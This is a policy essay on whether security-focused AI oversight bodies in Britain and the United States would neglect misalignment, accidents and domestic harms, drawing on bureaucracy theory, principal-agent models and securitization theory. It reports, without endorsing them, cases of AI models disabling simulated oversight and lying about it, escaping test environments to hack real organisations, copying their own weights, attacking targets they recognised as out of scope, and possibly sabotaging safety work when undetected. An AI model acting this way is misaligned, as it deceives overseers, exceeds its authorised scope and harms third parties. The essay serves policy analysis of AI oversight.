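# Would security-led AI oversight neglect misalignment and domestic harms?

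## What is security-led AI oversight, and what might it neglect?

Security-led AI oversight is government supervision of artificial intelligence in which defence, intelligence or cyber-security bodies, or others with a security mission, decide which risks officials test for and act on. It mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain and the United States have moved towards it since early 2025. Critics worry that a security mission pushes aside concerns about AI systems escaping human control, accidents, consumer harm, discrimination and civil liberties.

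In October 2026, President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, which Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force". It also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, along with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's main job is to coordinate the country's spy agencies, but he now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts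 work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Much of the technical work happens in two smaller institutes. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the dangers of advanced AI, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models and develops standards. CAISI was also called an AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

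### Five kinds of harm

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to do harm, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure.

An accident is harm that nobody intended and that the system was not aiming at. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Less dramatic accidents already happen. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

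Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. In laboratory tests, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled the simulated oversight and then made false statements about it when the researchers confronted them. The line between misalignment and accidents is blurry. Shah and colleagues count a case as misalignment if the system "knows" it is going against the developer's intent, but they use "knows" loosely enough to include a bias the system learned in training.

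Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or stop an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. In one laboratory study, a model did copy what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers, but in a setting the researchers controlled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for an actual loss of control: the system must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The report judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities, but its evidence ends before December 2025 and so leaves out the incidents of July 2026 described below. It also describes a "passive" form, in which people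 come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control wears away without any system resisting it.

Domestic harms are harms to a country's own residents from AI in ordinary use: consumer harm, discrimination, and loss of privacy or other civil liberties. Emotional dependence on chatbots is one example. OpenAI's own data, which the same report cites, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, a tiny share of a very large number of people. Civil liberties are a special case because security agencies may themselves cause the harm. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic insisted that the US Defense Department not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of citizens, and the department responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk".

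These categories overlap in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked a startup to cheat on a benchmark. Kervin (2026) writes in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* that nobody had told them not to. A week later, Anthropic reported that its models had left a test and broken into three organisations on their own (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026).

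To the startup, this was a break-in, which cyber-security agencies deal with every day. It was not misuse, since no human wanted the startup hacked. One could call it misalignment, because the models did something their developer had not intended, or an accident caused by careless instructions, as Kervin's title roughly suggests. It was also a small failure of containment. A cyber-security agency could deal thoroughly with the intrusion by closing the hole, warning the victims and demanding a better test environment, without ever asking why the models tried it. Investigating why is alignment research, which needs different skills.

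Progress on misuse also doesn't automatically help with misalignment, or the reverse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. A system that faithfully does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. A government that tests only for misuse can't assume that it has covered misalignment, and the same holds in reverse.

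### Three meanings of "security-led"

People use the phrase for quite different arrangements. In some, a security agency leads. Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, for example, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber-security within the defence department, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers then voluntarily submit those models for government review before release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

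In other cases a civilian body works under a security mission. AISI belongs to Britain's science and technology ministry, and its researchers are not intelligence officers. When the government renamed the institute, it also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

Sometimes only the vocabulary changes, and officials use "security" for the same tests that the same staff used to run as "safety". AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, made this kind of claim about the renaming, insisting that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, quoted the remark and disputed it, pointing out that the institute had also worked on public manipulation and social bias and had invited grant applications on both.

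Evidence from one of these arrangements may not apply to the others. An intelligence agency brings its own recruits, secrecy rules and working habits. A civilian institute with a new mission may keep its researchers but lose some of their topics. New vocabulary alone changes nothing at first, though it may influence later hiring and budgets. Even if AISI has kept all its work on misalignment, that would tell us fairly little about what the NSA would do in the same role.

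The October task force is partly security-led. An intelligence chief chairs it, but *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) described Clayton and the FTC's chairman as heading it together. The vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members.

### What would count as neglect

A government neglects a risk when the risk deserves work and no public body with the means to do that work is doing it. Fire brigades don't check restaurant kitchens for salmonella, but that isn't neglect if a food inspector does. Blaming the security mission for neglect also requires showing that the topic would have received more attention under a different mission. This is crowding out, in which one mission takes attention, staff or money that another would otherwise have had. The usual checks compare a body with its own past or with a similar body that has no security mission.

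Five observable signs bear on this. The easiest to find is the written mandate, in laws, orders, charters and official statements. For example, the British government stated in February 2025 that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Mandates can still be misleading, because formal responsibility often differs from real influence. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes power in the White House as somewhat informal and quick to shift. According to that piece, a cyber office with a few dozen staff reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order.

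Staffing and budgets are a better guide to priorities than a charter, because a topic listed in the charter won't get worked on if no one is assigned to it.

Security-led oversight might also neglect risks that its tests don't measure. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is a classified level of hacking capability. A model that hacked poorly but deceived its testers well would presumably fall below it. Hacking tests provide some evidence about loss of control, since a system would need hacking skills to escape, but they measure a model's capability, not its tendencies.

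The fourth sign is what a body publishes, and for security agencies it is the hardest sign to interpret. A civilian institute that publishes nothing on misalignment for two years has probably done little work on it, but an agency that classifies its work could have done a lot or none.

The last sign is which findings lead a body to delay a release, force a repair or impose a penalty. The task force's leaders have warned AI companies that they will not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. Stan relays a Bloomberg report that the group's first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules. What a body tests and acts on is the strongest evidence when outsiders can get it, and a mandate without testing or action is the weakest.

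A topic that seems to have disappeared from a body's work can have met one of four fates.

| Fate | What happened | Is it neglect? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | The body stopped the work and nobody else took it up | Yes, if the risk still matters |
| Moved to another body | A different agency now does the work | Depends on that agency's powers, staff and access to models |
| Kept under a new name | The work continues under another heading | No, unless the new heading covers less |
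| Never covered | No oversight body did the work before the security mission arrived | A gap, but the mission did not open it |

It can take time to tell whether a topic has moved to another body or been dropped. When AISI gave up work on bias, Meyer asked the British government who would monitor the problem instead and had received no reply by the time of publication, so an outsider could not yet have known which had happened. Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok", but only its later work could confirm or refute that reading of the announcement.

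The scope of the American task force's work is similarly unclear. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a risk report in three parts, covering cyber-security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last heading might refer to misalignment and loss of control, or it might mainly concern which company is responsible when something goes wrong.

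### The two positions

Those who expect neglect point out that attention and staff are limited. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, responded to AISI's new name by warning that a pared-back approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He doubted that the government had a plan to handle bias, discrimination and privacy elsewhere. In the United States, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted agencies and has contradictory impulses on regulation, which undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks at all. If that is right, moving work to another body offers little reassurance, because that body may be unable to do it.

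Defenders of the security mission reply that governments exist to protect citizens. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, called this "the main job of any government" when he announced AISI's new name. They can also point out that security concerns brought oversight back to Washington. The Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's AI rules in 2025. Klare lists evidence of rogue behaviour by advanced models among the developments that made it reconsider, which is evidence against the idea that security officials have no interest in misalignment. The task force has a consumer regulator near the top, and Trump has said that it will reach out to consumers and public interest groups. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that Clayton has been mostly well received in Washington so far. In Britain, testing for misalignment continued after the renaming.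 In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* on a UK safety evaluation in which AI agents took unauthorised actions online.

Both camps could turn out to be right, because they are partly arguing about different things. The critics' best evidence concerns bias and privacy, while the defenders' concerns dangerous capabilities and runaway agents. They also compare security-led oversight with different alternatives. Birtwistle compared the new AISI with the broader institute that came before it. In the United States, the defenders' natural comparison is with the hands-off policy of 2025, which makes almost any oversight look good.

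## Why might an agency built around adversaries overlook accidents and misalignment?

The argument that a security agency would neglect accidents and misalignment applies to any organisation with a strong purpose and limited staff, and doesn't assume that its officials are careless. Political scientists and economists developed it long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Mission and critical tasks

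In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each government agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the few jobs that front-line staff must do well if the agency is to cope with its main problem. Staff learn from those tasks what good work looks like and which facts deserve closer attention. Wilson said an agency has a sense of mission when most of its staff share its culture and believe in it. Staff with a sense of mission need less supervision, but they tend to do work outside that mission late, badly or not at all.

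The Social Security Administration, for example, was good at sending pensions to old people, and its staff cheered when it extended their working hours to serve pensioners better. Then it also had to run disability benefits, which meant deciding who really qualified, often amid disputes. The agency missed deadlines and morale collapsed, according to a review of Wilson's book by a policy consultant who blogs as davekasten. Wilson also describes the Agriculture Department trying to give away the food stamp programme, which was two-thirds of its budget, so agencies evidently don't take every power they can get.

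The FBI is a closer parallel, because its work is catching wrongdoers. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) cites Wilson's observation that the bureau long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and neglected drug distribution and other organised crime. Agents found robberies easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug work carried a risk of corruption and scandal. Both kinds of crime involved criminals to catch, so having an enemy wasn't enough to get the bureau's attention, and agents also had to be able to close the case.

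A cyber-security agency's critical task is to work out what hostile people can do and to stop them. When its staff assess a new frontier model, they will ask who could use it, against which targets, and how much it would help, and they will probably answer those questions well. But nothing in their training or daily routine prompts them to ask whether the model behaves badly when no hostile person is involved.

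Secrecy can hide an agency's neglect of accidents and misalignment. In any specialised organisation, one part struggles to understand or improve what another is doing. According to *Implementing Change*, on reforming intelligence analysis, classification makes this worse by compartmentalising information and ideas. *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (Kettl, 2012), an essay on Wilson's legacy, describes officials who each worked within the culture of their own level, until breakdowns between those cultures led to disaster. Similarly, if separate teams handle intrusion and misalignment, an AI incident that involves both could easily be missed.

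Wilson's account has limits. He relied on case histories and doubted that anyone would ever produce a real theory of organisations. His account also concerns staff's daily work, which an agency's name may not reveal. If researchers at a body with "security" in its title spend their days watching how models behave, his account implies a culture in which model behaviour matters.

### Rewarding the task that can be measured

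Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, derived a similar prediction from a mathematical model. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a principal (here, a minister or legislature) wants an agent (here, an agency) to do two tasks, one with results the principal can measure and one with results nobody can measure. The agent puts effort t₁ into the first and t₂ into the second, at a cost of C(t₁, t₂), and the principal pays a reward α₁ for each unit of measured result. The important quantity is C₁₂, the rate at which effort on the measured task raises the cost of additional effort on the unmeasured one. If C₁₂ > 0, the tasks are substitutes, for instance because they compete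 for the same specialists. If C₁₂ < 0, they are complements, and doing one makes the other easier.

The agent adds effort to each task until the cost of a bit more equals the reward for it. That means C₁ = α₁ for the measured task and C₂ = 0 for the unmeasured task, which earns no reward. The agent still does some unmeasured work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. Solving these two conditions shows what happens to the unmeasured task when the reward for the measured one rises:

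∂t₂/∂α₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − (C₁₂)²)

The denominator is always positive under their assumptions, so whenever C₁₂ > 0, rewarding the measured task drains effort from the other. A principal who understands this will hold the reward down. The best reward is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − (C₁₂)²/C₂₂)]

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The more the tasks compete (a larger C₁₂), the more the formula subtracts from the reward. In some cases the best reward is zero, even when the principal can measure the first task perfectly.

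A made-up example shows the effect. An institute has 100 staff-days to divide between hacking tests, which produce countable reports, and studies of how models behave when left alone, which don't. Staff like both kinds of work but get bored, so the next day on either task is worth 100 points to them, minus the days they have already spent on it. With no outside reward, they split their time evenly. Ministers then start praising and funding hacking tests, which adds 40 points to each day spent on them. Staff shift their time until the two tasks are equally attractive again, with 70 days on hacking tests and 30 on the studies (100 − 70 + 40 = 100 − 30). Suppose the public needs both kinds of work, so that its benefit is the square root of the product of the days spent on each.

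| Extra points per day of hacking tests | Days on hacking tests | Days on model behaviour | Reports (one per ten days of hacking tests) | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 | 7 | 46 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 30 |

Anyone counting reports would think the institute was getting better and better.

Ministers don't pay agencies for each report they produce, and Biber, a law professor who applied this literature to American agencies, acknowledges that Congress has only blunt tools, such as hostile hearings, budget changes and changes of jurisdiction. Biber still concludes that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with a goal that is easier to measure. This can happen even when an agency's staff share the aims of the politicians above them.

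An agency could avoid neglecting a goal by inventing better ways to measure it. Biber gives three reasons why many don't. Agencies that can't match private pay use a focused mission to attract recruits. They hire from professions that already know how to pursue that mission. And they carry on with their original goals even after legislators add new ones. In Biber's main case, Congress told the US Forest Service in 1960 and 1976 to weigh wildlife, recreation and scenery alongside timber. Yet the agency went on increasing the timber harvest through the 1980s and was slow to gather information on the spotted owl, which depends on old forests. These choices can't be attributed to the agency alone, because congressional appropriations committees and President Reagan were pressing for more timber at the time. Similarly, if an AI agency tests only for hacking, its own culture may be to blame, or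 it may be doing what the politicians overseeing it want.

Wilson and the economists disagree about the remedy. If the economists are right, better measures of model behaviour should lead staff to put effort back into accidents and misalignment. Wilson rejected the idea that agencies behave like firms maximising some consistent goal, and his account suggests that staff will keep neglecting this work until the agency hires different people or makes it a critical task.

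Another option is to separate the tasks. Based on their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Separation has costs too. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to argue that one organisation with competing missions can do better than two when the work needs coordination. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US federal agencies running more programmes performed worse, but it also warned that separating or ranking missions can itself cause goals to be neglected.

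### Testing the attacker and testing the model

Some important AI tests suit a security agency better than others. An attacker-help test measures how much more harm a person could do with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in a real laboratory, where 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading chatbots, and the rest had only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of the others, which was not a significant difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based problems than those without it. The studies measured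 different skills, and officials could argue over which matters more. But both compared people with and without AI and produced a number that is easy to use in a briefing.

A conduct test measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could sabotage safety research by doing it badly. The researchers found no sabotage, but warned that they might have missed a model inclined to it, partly because such a model might misbehave only when confident it would go undetected. Two of the models could, when asked, tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work.

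Conduct tests produce numbers, but it is hard to know what those numbers imply about behaviour in the real world. In *PropensityBench* (2025), models that rarely made unsafe choices under standard conditions (2.2% of the time in one case) made them far more often under pressure (up to 59.3% of the time). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for testing both what systems can do and what they tend to do, and describes the science of both as nascent. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that the study of tendencies lags behind because researchers have a formal model of abilities but no proper equivalent for tendencies. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, conduct tests are noisy measures, with a large σ².

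Tests of whether a model helps attackers also fit a security agency's habits. They involve an adversary and a target, and they lead to familiar actions, such as warning likely victims or restricting access. A bad result on a test of the model's own conduct points to a problem with the developer's training methods, which a security agency has less practice judging.

Sometimes a test of AI agents' hacking ability also reveals, by accident, how the agents behave, as when agents in a British evaluation took unauthorised actions online. AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July 2026, when it saw unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, against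 real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

A hacking test revealed misaligned behaviour, so security work and misalignment work may complement each other. But AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do, including in an attacker's hands. That is sensible if the worry is a human attacker, but risky if the model might attack someone on its own.

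### Causes with no enemy behind them

Misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm, most directly through training. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment, describes unsafe tendencies that no one explicitly taught and that emerge unpredictably as models grow.

AISI's follow-up to the July incident suggests the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the worst episode in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four or more pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces. The researchers suspect the cause is training that favours completing the task, but they call their evidence relatively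 indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Poor oversight is another cause. Developers can correct only the behaviour they notice, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident at the company. Competition makes both problems worse, since a company expecting a rival's launch next month has a reason to cut testing short. A security agency would notice a race between companies or countries, but it may see the race as a contest with a foreign power, and then it might advise going faster.

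Accidents are similar. In the earlier example of the burnt-out power line, there is no one to deter or arrest, and the remedy is dull work on instructions, information and design.

### Why security agencies might do better

A strong reply from defenders of security-led oversight is that security agencies routinely plan for the worst case and don't wait for proof of hostile intent before protecting something valuable. Military planners have spent decades preparing for wars that never happened, while a civilian regulator may hesitate over a danger that has never occurred.

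Security agencies are also used to insiders who can't be trusted. They limit what each employee can access, keep logs, and assume that someone with a clearance may still betray them. This approach applies quite naturally to AI. The scenario in Souly and colleagues' tests, an AI research assistant that quietly sabotages its employer's safety work, is essentially an insider threat. Containment can work even if nobody understands why the model misbehaved. But developers sell models to work in many people's email, code and accounts, where they are harder to contain, so the reason a model misbehaves matters a great deal.

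A security focus can also bring money and access. In the illustrative example, staff-days were fixed at 100. If ministers' enthusiasm for hacking tests adds 40 points a day but also brings 40 more staff-days, the institute spends 90 days on hacking tests and still spends 50 on model behaviour. Whether security crowds out other work depends on whether the budget keeps pace with the new priority, which is why critics and defenders argue over the reorganisation of US homeland security after 2001.

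AISI's access seems to have widened. Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues could read it for all eight models they studied, including OpenAI's, with hacking safeguards switched off. It's unclear how much the institute's security mission contributed to this. The access also didn't include the training process, where the suspected cause lies. An agency with legal powers might get more access if it thought to ask for it.

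Security agencies can compel attention. A warning from an intelligence chief reaches a head of government faster than one from a standards institute. If officials come to see AI as an existential threat, a process scholars call securitization, governments may devote exceptional money and powers to it. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine-safety programme, suggests that defence bodies can also take accidents very seriously when they choose to.

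### What would tell the two arguments apart

If the neglect argument is right, an agency whose hacking test turns up misconduct by a model will fix the test environment and move on. AISI tightened its security, but it also investigated the model's behaviour and tried the same kind of scenario on other models. In 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. AISI's response is evidence for the defenders of security-led oversight, though the institute already employed alignment researchers. The evidence would be stronger if an intelligence agency with no alignment team set one up.

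Staffing figures would also help if they showed both total days and shares of staff time. If days spent on model behaviour fall while an agency's budget grows, something is crowding that work out. If they rise more slowly than days spent on hacking tests, the agency has changed its priorities, but model behaviour may still get more staff time than it would have without the security mission.

If an agency delayed a release solely because of how a model behaved, when the model gave attackers no unusual help, that would be stronger evidence. Requests for training details would also support the defenders' case, since an agency interested only in attackers has little use for them.

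Some of the neglect may have nothing to do with security. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies equally to a civilian institute whose funders like countable results. Better tests of conduct would help separate this explanation from Wilson's account of mission. If civilian institutes adopted the tests and security agencies with the same access did not, the difficulty of measurement could no longer explain the gap, and Wilson's account would look much stronger.

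## What does securitization theory predict for misalignment?

Wilson and the economists explain what agencies do with the tasks they already have. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), deals with an earlier stage, when politicians declare an issue a matter of survival and try to get others to agree. It gives a different reason to worry about how security-led oversight would handle misalignment, because officials could talk constantly about runaway AI and still treat it as a contest with another country.

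### How an issue becomes a security issue

According to the theory, calling something a security issue is an act as well as a description. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book's comparison with betting, giving a promise and naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. A president who says that something threatens the nation's survival is asking voters and legislators to allow things they would normally refuse.

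The securitizing actor is the person who makes the claim. The referent object is what the actor says must survive, often a state, though it can be an economy, a culture or a species. The claim also needs an audience, such as a parliament, the public or allied governments. If the audience accepts the claim, the actor can take exceptional measures, such as emergency spending, secret programmes or limits on people's rights. If the audience rejects it, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

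In spring 2020, for example, governments told people that a virus threatened their lives and their hospitals, and most people accepted school closures and orders to stay at home. Influenza kills many people every winter without any of this. Covid was new and much deadlier, which explains much of the difference, but governments still had to persuade people, and securitization theorists study that persuasion. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's description of security as "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". The theory therefore concerns what people do once they treat misaligned AI as a matter of survival, and can't settle how dangerous it is.

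Wæver was wary of the security label. When some scholars in the 1990s wanted to extend it to the environment, poverty and gender equality, he criticised them for ignoring what an "us-and-them" logic would do to politics in those fields, according to Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023). Emergencies also cut debate short and concentrate power. In the long run, the theory's founders preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics, where people bargain over trade-offs and can change their minds. For misalignment, ordinary politics would mean measures such as published test results, safety standards, liability law and open debate about how much caution is justified.

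### Two versions of the AI threat

One version of the threat is that a rival's AI endangers the nation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. This was the commission's top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

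In the other version, AI itself endangers humanity, whoever builds it. Many leading experts signed a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects remarks by US policymakers and experts that express both versions, some about AI as a threat to humanity as a whole and others about foreign adversaries and terrorists misusing it.

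| | A rival's AI threatens the nation | AI itself threatens humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The country, or "the free world" | Everyone, including people in rival countries |
| Source of danger | A foreign government that gets there first or steals the technology | A system that people can't control |
| Easy to notice | Espionage, foreign military use, falling behind | Deceptive models, weak tests, developers cutting corners |
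| Easy to overlook | Faults in the country's own models | Hostile governments, and disputes over who speaks for humanity |
| Likely measures | Faster development, secrecy, export controls | Limits on development, inspections, shared safety research |

If an American company's model copied itself onto a server abroad, an official who thinks mainly about rivals would ask whether a foreign government had helped and whether it could now use the model, and would probably classify the incident. Those are sensible questions, since a stolen model is dangerous too. An official who thinks mainly about AI as the threat would ask why the model did it and whether other models might do the same. That official would want to warn every leading developer, including the Chinese ones, whom the first official would be least likely to tell.

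Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make misalignment more likely by leaving less time to solve the problem, drawing money away from safety research, and making it harder for the United States and China to work on safety together. Secrecy would also make public debate harder. They quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. It recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

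Securitization theory gives a reason to doubt that a government racing to build AI would use its lead to work on safety. A leader who has persuaded the country that second place means ruin will struggle to explain why it should now slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing would help with misalignment, because a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it and spend extra time on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner seems to assume both that China wouldn't start a preventive war and that an American government would care enough about safety to use its lead this way.

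### Why warnings on behalf of humanity tend to fail

*Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) examines security claims on a scale larger than the single state. The Cold War is a standard example, since each side claimed to defend a whole way of life. Humanity has no parliament that could vote for emergency measures, and Buzan and Wæver note that it is difficult to find an audience for threats at the level of the whole system, whereas states easily cast each other as threats.

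Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, tried to explain why great powers so often fail to act on threats to everyone, which he called "macrosecuritization failure". His dissertation abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, argues that the outcome depends on whether a story about protecting humanity or one about protecting the nation prevails among the great powers. Three conditions influence which one prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how powerful the domestic groups promoting each story are and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. When the national story prevails, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared threat.

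The dissertation covers three cases. The first is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority run the most dangerous nuclear work, but it would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The second is the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale. The third is AI since 2014.

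All three conditions seem to favour the national story about AI. The United States and China are competing for position, American leaders talk about winning, and AI companies have money and access to politicians. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people with American ties created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

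But Washington hasn't fully accepted the national story. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on beating China would hardly do that.

Failures like these also have explanations other than rivalry. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall builds on Sears to ask why the world kept the atomic bomb. Rendall's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons. First, when the bomb was invented, politicians disagreed about whether it threatened humanity, and by the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built so much around the weapons that they were hard to give up. Second, nuclear war is unlikely in any one year,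 so each generation can enjoy the benefits of deterrence and leave most of the risk to later ones.

Rendall thinks misaligned AI could follow the same pattern, with a risk that seems fairly low at each step but becomes high over time. If so, even a country with no rival could neglect misalignment, and so could a civilian agency. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for a different cause in how warnings of extinction call for people to think of humanity's time as limited.

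### Neglect or distortion?

Securitization theory gives more reason to expect officials who adopt the national version to distort the problem of misalignment than to ignore it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a good test because it is a national-security document by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who take loss of control seriously. Their section on it, alongside ones on strategic competition and terrorism, covers AI agents that escape human control and AI that speeds up its own development. Their main proposal is a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival's project that comes too close to dominance. Sabotage might stop a dangerous project abroad, but it would do nothing about a commercial model at home that deceives its users. They do discuss aligning AI agents, but in a chapter that also deals with making chips and attracting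 foreign AI scientists.

Misalignment can also enter the national version as an argument against racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions that would lead a country to race also give states reason to agree not to. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both hold, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes, which makes great-power war more likely. The race would also raise the risk of losing control of the system and undermine liberal democracy, presumably because whoever controlled such a system would be hard to hold to account.

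Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states could verify each other's compliance with such an agreement, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and wouldn't be integrated into a country's economy. This looks like the weakest step in their argument. The companies building the most capable models also sell them to the public, so an inspector would struggle to tell where ordinary product development ends and a superintelligence project begins. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If verification is hard, the warning about racing could still be right, but states would have more trouble escaping the trap.

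In an oversight body, distortion would mean focusing on the parts of misalignment that involve a foreign power. Officials might worry about spies planting hidden instructions in a model, stolen models running without safeguards, or careless laboratories in China. They would be less keen to investigate an American company's training methods if fixing them would mean the country lost its lead. Researchers could check for distortion by comparing how an agency reacts when an American model and a Chinese model misbehave in the same way. If it publicised the Chinese result and kept quiet about the American one, that would be good evidence of distortion, while silence about both would look more like neglect.

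The theory predicts that domestic harms are more likely than misalignment to be neglected. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats are easier to securitize than familiar commercial products, because people can't check claims about such threats against their own experience. Millions of people use chatbots every day, so few would accept that emotional dependence or biased answers justified emergency powers. These harms would then stay in ordinary politics, where Wæver would want them, but might get less money and attention while ministers dealt with emergencies.

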